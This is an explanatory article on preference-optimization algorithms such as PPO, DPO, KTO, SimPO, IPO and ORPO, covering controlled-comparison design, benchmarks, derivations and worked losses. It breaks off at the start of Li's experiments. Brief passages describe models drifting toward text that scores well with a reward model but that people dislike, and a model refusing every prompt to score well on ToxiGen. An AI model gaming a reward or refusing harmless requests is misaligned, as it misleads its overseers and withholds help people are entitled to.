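# Comparing preference-optimization algorithms on a fixed base model

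## What is held fixed, what is varied and what is measured

Preference optimization is a stage in training language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. People or other models first judge which of two answers to a prompt is better, and training then makes answers like the better one more likely. Researchers have proposed dozens of algorithms for this. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implements 51 algorithms for this and neighbouring stages in a single piece of software. Many of these algorithms were introduced with a claim to beat their predecessors. Testing such a claim requires changing the algorithm and keeping everything else the same. The results also bear on which part of training makes an assistant helpful, cautious or inclined to particular values.

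### The training sequence

A pretrained base model is a language model that has learned only to predict how text continues, from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. It can supply many facts but does not behave like an assistant. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He prompted Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, answered the same prompt in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

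Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect instructions and example answers, then train the model to reproduce the answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model learns to follow instructions and use the format of a conversation.

Preference optimization usually follows SFT. Lambert explains that it works on whole responses, while SFT works on the next token, and that it also shows the model what kind of answer to avoid. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

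Preference optimization starts from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, of which a judge has chosen one and rejected the other. The judge may be a human annotator or another language model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses pairs that come from votes on public web forums. Developers can use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, higher for the kind of answers that judges chose.

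A model trained only to maximize its reward-model score can drift into text that scores well but that people don't like. To limit this drift, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, the model on which preference optimization begins. They call this copy the reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the system being trained). The KL penalty lowers the training reward as the model departs from the reference policy. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. A number called beta sets the penalty's weight.

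Four algorithms recur in the comparisons:

- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) has the model write fresh answers during training, scores them with a reward model and shifts the model towards higher scores, less the KL penalty.
- DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) does without a separate reward model and works on stored preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy.
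- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) raises or lowers the probability of single answers that carry a label of good or bad, so it does not need pairs at all.
- SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, uses no reference policy, and aims for a set margin between chosen and rejected.

PPO is online because it trains on answers the model generates during training. DPO, KTO and SimPO are offline. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) classifies all three as methods that train on a fixed set of answers.

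### What a controlled comparison holds equal

A controlled comparison of algorithms uses the same starting checkpoint, prompts, preference labels, tuning effort, training budget and evaluation for every run, because changing any one of these can affect the result.

The starting checkpoint can matter a great deal. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) applied DPO to two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The version they fine-tuned themselves on open chat data scored 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of helpfulness, and Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 40.3%. The algorithm was the same in both runs, so it does not explain the 22-point gap. The checkpoint does not explain all of it either, because the preference pairs also differed.

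Even when prompts and labels are held fixed, algorithms take them in different forms. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that KTO was designed for unpaired answers. To run KTO on paired data, *GAW-PO* (2026), which introduces a new algorithm, splits each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. The labels stay the same, but the training data no longer shows which two answers were paired. In PPO, the labels affect the model being trained only through the reward model's scores.

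The training budget is even harder to hold fixed, because equal data does not mean equal computation. Ivison and colleagues gave PPO and DPO the same labelled examples. On their largest comparison dataset, which had about 61,000 pairs, PPO took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Equalizing computing time instead would make it a different comparison, perhaps with a different winner.

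Tuning effort means the work of finding good settings, above all the learning rate (the size of each training step) and beta. Using the same settings for every method does not tune them equally well, because the best settings differ between methods. Meng and colleagues searched for DPO's beta between 0.01 and 0.1 and for SimPO's between 2 and 2.5, since beta scales a different quantity in each formula, and they found that the best learning rate also varied by method. Li used one learning rate for all loss functions (the formulas that the algorithms minimize) in the main runs. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, instead tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for every loss function and compared the best results. Li's design measures the effect of changing the loss function within a shared training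 setup. The search by Gorbatovski and colleagues comes closer to measuring the best that each loss function can achieve, which is more relevant to a claim that one algorithm is better than another.

One evaluation setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. For one of their setups, Meng and colleagues searched for a good temperature using the DPO model and then used it for every method. This treats the methods equally in one sense, but a temperature that suits DPO may not suit the other methods.

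Papers that introduce a method seldom meet all these conditions. Li complains that each one uses its own models, data and tests. One reason is the computation required, since a search over six values of beta and four learning rates takes 24 training runs for a single algorithm on a single model. Another is that inventors know the quirks of their own method and have every reason to get it working. Meng and colleagues warned that earlier work may have tuned its baselines too little, and they tuned theirs with more care than most. Even so, their search covered three settings of the loss function for DPO and twelve for SimPO, each of which they could combine with four learning rates. Some of this difference is unavoidable because only SimPO has a margin to set, but it still gives SimPO more chances at a lucky result.

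In *GAW-PO*, from October 2026, the baselines still mostly run on settings from existing recipes. The original paper on IPO, a variant of DPO, offers no recipe for language models, so the experimenters gave it DPO's setting. SimPO did not learn at all with the learning rate from its official code, so they switched it to the rate that most of the other baselines shared. These choices are not careless, and the paper is open about them. But because SimPO's recommended setting failed, it may well have performed better with further tuning.

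### What "the same base" means

In these papers, "the same base model" usually means the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The "base model" in Li's tables is Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which Alibaba had already finished training as an assistant. Ivison and colleagues start every main run from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 already trained with SFT. Meng and colleagues' "Base" setup begins with a round of SFT on about 200,000 conversations. They could not establish whether the checkpoints in their "Instruct" setup had already undergone preference optimization.

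Whether the starting model is pretrained or already fine-tuned matters for any conclusion about where a behavior comes from. On the combined safety score of Ivison and colleagues, the pretrained Llama 2 gets 32.7, while Tülu 2, the fine-tuned starting point, gets 91.8. Most of the possible improvement has therefore happened before any of the compared algorithms is applied. Fewer experiments start preference optimization from the pretrained model itself, though Gorbatovski and colleagues include some.

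### The measures

Much of the evidence comes from five benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure helpfulness, ToxiGen and XSTest measure safety, and GSM8K measures mathematical ability. In the table, the details of the helpfulness benchmarks come from Meng and colleagues, those of the safety benchmarks from Ivison and colleagues, and the size of GSM8K from Li.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Score | One point |
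|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 general instructions | Share of comparisons won against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | About 8 prompts, before any adjustment for length |
| Arena-Hard | 500 technical problems | Share of comparisons won against an early GPT-4, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 5 prompts |
| ToxiGen | Prompts that invite hateful text, 500 for each targeted group | Share of completions that a classifier labels toxic (lower is better) | 1 completion in 100 |
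| XSTest | 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests | F1 score for refusals | About 4 prompts near the top of the scale |
| GSM8K | 1,319 school mathematics problems | Share of correct final answers | About 13 problems |

A win rate of 50% means parity with the opponent. Automatic judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also offers a length-controlled win rate. Arena-Hard, in the version that Meng and colleagues used, does not correct for length. The ranking of algorithms can depend on the benchmark. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with CPO, another offline algorithm, whose answers were about 50% longer on average. When both started from an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, CPO scored higher on Arena-Hard (22.6% to 21.0%) but much lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (23.8% to 32.1%).

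Both helpfulness scores measure how much a particular judge likes the responses. Ivison and colleagues trained a model with PPO for longer than usual, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising while its scores on GSM8K and a test of exact instruction-following fell. A gain on AlpacaEval 2 may therefore reflect little more than a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences.

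The F1 score on XSTest combines the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are responses to unsafe requests. A model that refuses nothing scores 0, and one that refuses everything scores about 62 because it also refuses all 250 harmless requests. ToxiGen doesn't penalize refusals of harmless requests, so a model could do well on it by refusing every prompt.

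A model's GSM8K score depends on the rule a program uses to find the final answer in the model's text, even though GSM8K seems the most objective of the five. Li scored the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at 62.9% with a lenient rule and at 10.7% with a strict one. Under the strict rule, an algorithm that only improves a model's formatting can appear to improve its arithmetic.

Small gaps on any of these tests may be noise. Gorbatovski and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.85 points for a DPO model that scored 23.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and an interval of ±1.8 points for the same model's 17.5% on Arena-Hard. Those margins reflect the limited number of test prompts. Training adds more noise. When Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, changing only the random seed, the GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 2 points.

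### Spread, main effect and interaction

Three terms describe how much a factor matters. The scores below are invented.

| | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Model B | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| Average | 50 | 51 | |

The spread is the difference between the best and worst results when one factor varies. The spread between algorithms is 4 points on model A and 2 points on model B. The spread between models is 20 points under algorithm X.

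A factor's main effect is the average change from switching that factor, taken across the levels of the other factor. Switching from model A to model B adds 17 points on average, and switching from X to Y adds 1.

However, the main effect of the algorithm hides a difference between the models. Y is 4 points better than X on model A but 2 points worse on model B. This dependence on the model is called an interaction. If the two main effects added up, model A with algorithm Y would score 42.5. It scores 44, so the interaction in that cell is 1.5 points. Where interactions are large, the best algorithm can only be identified for a particular model.

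The spread between the best and worst scores needs careful interpretation because it grows with the number of things compared. If eight algorithms are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best and worst will differ by about 2.3 points on average, by chance alone. The spread also depends on which settings are compared. An experimenter who compares a tiny model with a large one will find that the choice of model has a very large effect.

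### The question behind the comparisons

If careful experiments find only a small spread between algorithms, the choice of algorithm must contribute little to the finished assistant's alignment, meaning its helpfulness, its safety and the values it expresses. That alignment might instead come from at least three other sources. The first is pretraining. Lambert describes a view that later training only draws out and amplifies behaviour the pretrained base model already contains, although he rejects the strong form of this view, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that alignment is mostly a matter of style and format. The second is the fine-tuning data, which had already raised Tülu 2's safety score substantially. The third is something that all the algorithms share, most obviously the preference pairs.

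A small difference between two algorithms does not show how much either one improved the starting checkpoint. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced DPO with SimPO and kept the data and the starting checkpoint, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT, fixed. Across eleven benchmarks, SimPO averaged about 1 point less than DPO but 5.2 points more than the starting checkpoint.

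## How the algorithms differ, and why theory expects them to agree

PPO and DPO have little in common in practice, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives DPO from the same objective that PPO maximizes. Under ideal conditions, the two algorithms therefore produce the same model. Four other offline algorithms, KTO, SimPO, IPO and ORPO, change parts of that derivation and don't have the same guarantee, but they also push a model towards chosen answers and away from rejected ones.

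### Reward minus a penalty

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model $\pi$ gives to that answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reference policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

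The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts from a dataset $D$ and answers that the model writes. The logarithm, which is natural throughout, measures how much likelier the model makes an answer than the reference policy did. Its average over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the second term is the KL penalty. With beta at 0.1, the penalty for an answer that has become twice as likely is 0.07 units of reward.

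A unit of reward gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Developers train a reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best model.

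The Bradley–Terry model also rules out cycles. If judges usually prefer A to B and B to C, the model implies that they usually prefer A to C. Human judgements do contain cycles, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out, and no Bradley–Terry reward function can reproduce them.

### The model that maximizes the objective

Rafailov and colleagues work out the best possible model in a few lines. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum and leaves its location unchanged:

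$$\min_{\pi} \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, it can move inside the first logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

This would be a KL divergence if the lower part of the fraction were a probability distribution, but it does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, repairs that and defines a new model:

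$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with the probability of each answer multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

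### The price of a rare answer

Comparing two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference policy makes answer $a$ 10,000 times less likely than answer $b$. For the two to become equally likely, the exponential must equal 10,000. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so with beta at 0.1, $a$ needs about 0.92 more reward than $b$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means judges must prefer $a$ about 72% of the time. With beta at 0.5, the required gap rises to 4.6 and the preference rate to 99%.

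A factor of 10,000 is modest for long texts, because small differences between tokens multiply. Over 100 tokens, it means each token of $a$ is on average about 9% less likely. If each token were half as likely, the log of the total factor, multiplied by a beta of 0.1, would be 6.9, which corresponds to a preference of 99.9%.

The same arithmetic holds for kinds of answers. If the reference policy refuses some request once in 10,001 attempts, and every refusal earns 0.92 more reward than every other answer, the optimal model refuses half the time. Preference optimization can therefore make rare behaviour common, but the rarer the behaviour is in the starting checkpoint, the larger the reward advantage it needs. An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, so Rafailov and colleagues assume a reference policy that gives every answer some probability. Language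 models do this in principle, but in practice PPO can score an answer only if the model writes it, and DPO can compare it directly only if it appears in the dataset.

A strong preference in the reference policy can also outweigh a majority of judges. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, prove this for DPO on contradictory labels. If 60% of judges prefer $a$ and 40% prefer $b$, the optimum at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of $a$ over $b$ by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference policy makes $b$ more than 58 times as likely as $a$, the optimal model still produces $b$ more often. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since a KL penalty is meant to resist weak evidence. As beta approaches zero, the optimal model converges to always giving the answer with the highest reward, and minority preferences disappear from its output.

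### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels:

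$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, and to choose the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. Write $s(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The DPO loss for one pair is then

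$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with $\beta s(y)$ in place of the reward. Every Bradley–Terry reward function corresponds to some model in this way, up to a constant for each prompt, so the substitution loses no generality.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, where the margin is the quantity inside the brackets of the loss, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate and produce poor text.

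### How PPO approaches the same target

Each round of PPO has four steps:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the training program subtracts $\beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ from the score.
3. A further learned function estimates how much reward to expect at each point of the answer. The difference between what a token brought and what the function predicted is the token's advantage, $A$.
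4. The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, lowers that of tokens with a negative one, and starts the next round.

The update maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(q\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $q$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer, and clip holds $q$ between the two limits. With epsilon at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. Clipping limits how far the model moves in one round, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts over the whole of training.

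### Four departures from DPO

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) keeps the two log-ratios of DPO but replaces the logistic curve with a squared distance to a target:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ has the same role as beta. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between chosen and rejected grows, while IPO's loss starts to rise again once the gap exceeds a target of $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 when $\tau$ is 0.1. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that, because this target is fixed, a model can reach an IPO loss of zero and still give the rejected answer a higher probability. If the rejected answer's log-probability is 6 higher than the chosen one's under the reference policy, it is still 1 higher at zero loss, which makes the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely.

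KTO's loss for an answer with a good label and for one with a bad label is, respectively,

$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y)-z_0)\big)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-s(y))\big)\big]$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of desirable and undesirable answers. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference policy, so a model that makes everything in the dataset more likely also raises the reference point. To save compute, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO includes the reference point but not loss aversion.

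KTO also treats surprising labels differently from DPO. If the number inside $\sigma$ is $-5$, the model strongly contradicts the label. DPO's gradient weight is then 99% of its maximum, while KTO's is proportional to $\sigma(-5)\times\sigma(5)$, which is less than 0.01. This protects KTO from mislabelled data, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it also risks ignoring correct examples that are difficult.

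SimPO drops the reference policy and divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The chosen answer must lead by more than the margin $\gamma$ for the loss to fall below that of a 50/50 guess. Meng and colleagues argue that a model's average log-probability is close to what determines its output, whereas DPO's ratio to the reference policy isn't used during generation. They found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Without a reference policy, there is also no explicit penalty for rare answers. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model near its starting point, and they measured a low KL divergence.

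ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines SFT and preference optimization in one stage. Let $p(y)$ be the exponential of an answer's average log-probability per token, which is a typical token probability. Then

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term is an ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second term compares the odds of the two answers, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

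DPO, IPO and SimPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between two answers' scores. KTO is pointwise, because it adjusts each answer's score separately. ORPO's comparison term is also pairwise, but its SFT term uses only the chosen answer.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* usefully classifies all these methods by their preference model, how they stay near the reference policy, and where their data comes from. The paper also describes them as special cases of a single objective, but its theorem lists only DPO, IPO and an older method called SLiC-HF. The unifying formula takes the gap between two log-ratios as input. KTO doesn't fit it because it doesn't use pairs, and SimPO doesn't fit because it has no reference policy. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest treating SimPO as if its reference policy were uniform, meaning that every text is equally likely. This makes the formulas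 more similar, but it replaces the starting checkpoint with a very different reference.

### One pair under five losses

Take a prompt whose chosen answer has 20 tokens and whose rejected answer has 40. Partway through training, the log-probabilities are as follows.

| | Tokens | Reference policy | Model now | Change, $s(y)$ | Model's average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 20 | −32 | −30 | +2 | −1.5 |
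| Rejected answer | 40 | −50 | −52 | −2 | −1.3 |

For DPO, the gap between the changes is 4. Multiplying by a beta of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.4, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.4)$, or about 0.51.

SimPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by beta, and doesn't use the change from the reference model. With beta at 2, the chosen answer scores −3.0 and the rejected answer −2.6. Subtracting a gamma of 1 from the difference leaves a margin of −1.4, and the loss is about 1.62. The rejected answer is less likely as a whole because it is twice as long, but it is more likely per token, so it gets the higher SimPO score.

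KTO handles the two answers separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues allow the reference point to be set to zero if developers have run SFT on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference policy. With beta at 0.1 and both weights at 1, each answer then has a loss of $1-\sigma(0.2)$, or 0.45.

| Algorithm | Settings | Loss under the reference policy | Loss now |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | beta 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
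| IPO | tau 0.1 | 25 | 1 |
| KTO, average of the two answers | beta 0.1, $z_0$ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| SimPO | beta 2, gamma 1 | 1.87 | 1.62 |
| ORPO | lambda 0.1 | 1.70 | 1.58 |

The numbers are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a row. Every loss has fallen, so all five algorithms reward the change so far, but they differ in what they push for next. IPO pushes the gap from 4 to 5 and no further. DPO and KTO keep pushing with diminishing force. If the log-probability of the chosen answer stays the same, that of the rejected answer must fall from −52 to −80 before SimPO's margin reaches zero. About 95% of ORPO's loss comes from its SFT term, so at this setting ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen answer.

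The example also shows why SimPO's usual beta is about 20 times DPO's. SimPO divides an answer's total log-probability by its length, so a beta of 2 is equivalent to a beta of 0.1 on the total for a 20-token answer, and 0.05 for a 40-token answer. In this pair, SimPO pushes the chosen answer up twice as hard as DPO does, and the rejected answer down about as hard as DPO does.

### When PPO and DPO share an optimum

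Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, set out when the two methods must perform equally well. They measure performance by the original objective, true reward minus the KL penalty. PPO here stands for the two-stage procedure of training a reward model and then maximizing its score. With the same reference policy and the same beta, both methods reach the best possible value if all of the following hold:

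- The Bradley–Terry model describes how judges choose.
- Some setting of the reward model's weights reproduces the true reward exactly.
- Some setting of the language model's weights reproduces $\pi^*$ exactly.
- The methods have unlimited preference data, drawn from the reference policy, and optimize perfectly.

These conditions do not make IPO agree with them. IPO belongs to a wider family whose optimum, in the form that *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives, is

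$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the source of rival answers $y'$, $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling to add up to 1", and $\Psi$ is a function that converts a probability of winning into a reward. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average is the ordinary reward minus a constant, so the optimum is the same as for PPO and DPO. IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption. It sets $\Psi(p)=p$, so an answer's reward is its average win rate.

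The change matters most for one-sided preferences. At a beta of 0.1, the 10,000-times-rarer answer still needs a lead of 0.92, but under IPO that lead is in average win rate and cannot exceed 1. If it wins 95% of its comparisons, it would become only as likely as a rival that wins 3%. Log-odds have no upper limit. If the dataset holds each pair once, with one label, the observed win rate is 100% and the log-odds are infinite. Given enough freedom, DPO can then keep widening the gap between the two answers indefinitely, and the KL penalty stops restraining it. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports this as the original argument for IPO, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that a small synthetic experiment supported it. In real training, a short run at a small learning rate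 usually ends long before the gap becomes extreme.

### Limited models and limited data

Real models cannot represent every reward function or every policy. Shi and colleagues analyze how these limits affect PPO and DPO, still assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model cannot represent the best policy, PPO does at least as well as DPO, and in some environments strictly better. PPO optimizes the true reward over the policies the language model can represent, while DPO fits the policy whose implied rewards best explain the preferences, which may be a different one. If the language model can represent the best policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO has the advantage, because PPO then optimizes a faulty reward. If both models fall short, either algorithm can do better. The two tie when the reward model can express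 exactly the same rewards as the language model.

Shi and colleagues consider a weak language model the more likely problem, because even a simple reward can become a complicated target for the policy. A reward model gives a finished answer a single score, but a language model must choose the first token before the rest exists. Its probabilities therefore have to reflect how well every possible continuation would score, weighted by how likely each one is under the reference policy.

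They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using a harmlessness classifier as the true reward and three random seeds. They weakened the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its final layers. Two-stage training did better than an online version of DPO when only the language model was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. These results fit the theory, but the weaknesses were artificial, and nobody knows which case applies to a given pairing of an 8-billion-parameter model and a reward model.

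PPO may have another advantage when data is finite. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which answers have two tokens and the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. After $n$ preference pairs, a reward model that exploits this sparsity can reach an error of order $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because its implied reward mixes the few relevant features with the reference policy's existing tendencies. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000 and a million pairs, these rates are about 0.00007 for the reward model and 0.001 for DPO, ignoring constants.

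The comparison favours PPO less than it seems. Achieving the smaller figure requires a search over sets of features that is impractical at scale. For a practical method, Shi and colleagues can guarantee only a figure on the order of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is about 0.008 in this example and no better than DPO's. Developers do not normally train reward models with either method. Better evidence comes from their experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 real preference pairs, in which an ordinary reward model ranked answers more accurately than DPO's implied reward when data were scarce.

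### Answers missing from the data

A pairwise loss constrains the gap between two answers' log-probabilities but not their overall level. Suppose that in the worked example both log-probabilities fall by another 20, to −50 and −72. The gap between the changes is still 4, so the DPO loss remains 0.51 and the IPO loss remains 1, even though the chosen answer is almost 500 million times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other texts, and if none of them appear in the dataset, the loss does not measure whether they are good or bad. KTO's average loss would rise slightly, from 0.45 to 0.48. Researchers call a fall in the probability of chosen answers likelihood displacement.

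If the data covered every possible answer, this could not happen unnoticed, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the probability of some other compared answer would have to rise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* presents a theorem by Song and colleagues (2024) on how much the data must cover to guarantee reaching the optimum. DPO and IPO need data that cover the answers of every policy the training might consider, while online methods such as PPO need data that cover only the best policy's answers. PPO calculates its KL penalty on text the model has just written, so a drift into strange answers immediately lowers the reward.

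However, PPO generates new answers without collecting new human judgements. Its reward model is trained on a fixed set of pairs and may misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on. The theorem covers each method's worst-case guarantees, not how much their benchmark scores will differ.

### Imperfect optimization

In DPO, the formula that ties the implied reward to the KL penalty holds exactly only at the optimum. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that nothing enforces the penalty during training. A DPO run that stops after one pass through the data ends short of $\pi^*$, at a policy that depends on the learning rate and the order of the examples. PPO also stops early, and it has more sources of error because it relies on noisy samples and an estimated advantage.

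In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 training runs with different settings and methods, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. Shi and colleagues attribute this result to PPO's weak reward model. But Rafailov and colleagues also ran PPO with the classifier itself supplying the reward, and DPO still obtained more reward. With a perfect reward model, PPO should have at least tied with DPO, so the remaining gap must come from how well PPO was optimized.

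## Many loss functions in one training framework

The derivations above suggest that models trained on the same data with different losses should be broadly similar. Li's preprint of March 2026 tests this. It reports about 240 training runs, which cost a total of roughly $705 in GPU time. The paper has results for 24 of the 51 algorithms in Li's software, and PPO is not one of the 24.

Every run starts from Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B or 7B parameters and trains on the 7,473 problems in GSM8K's training set. The offline preference methods use pairs of the models' own answers, while SFT uses the dataset's reference solutions.

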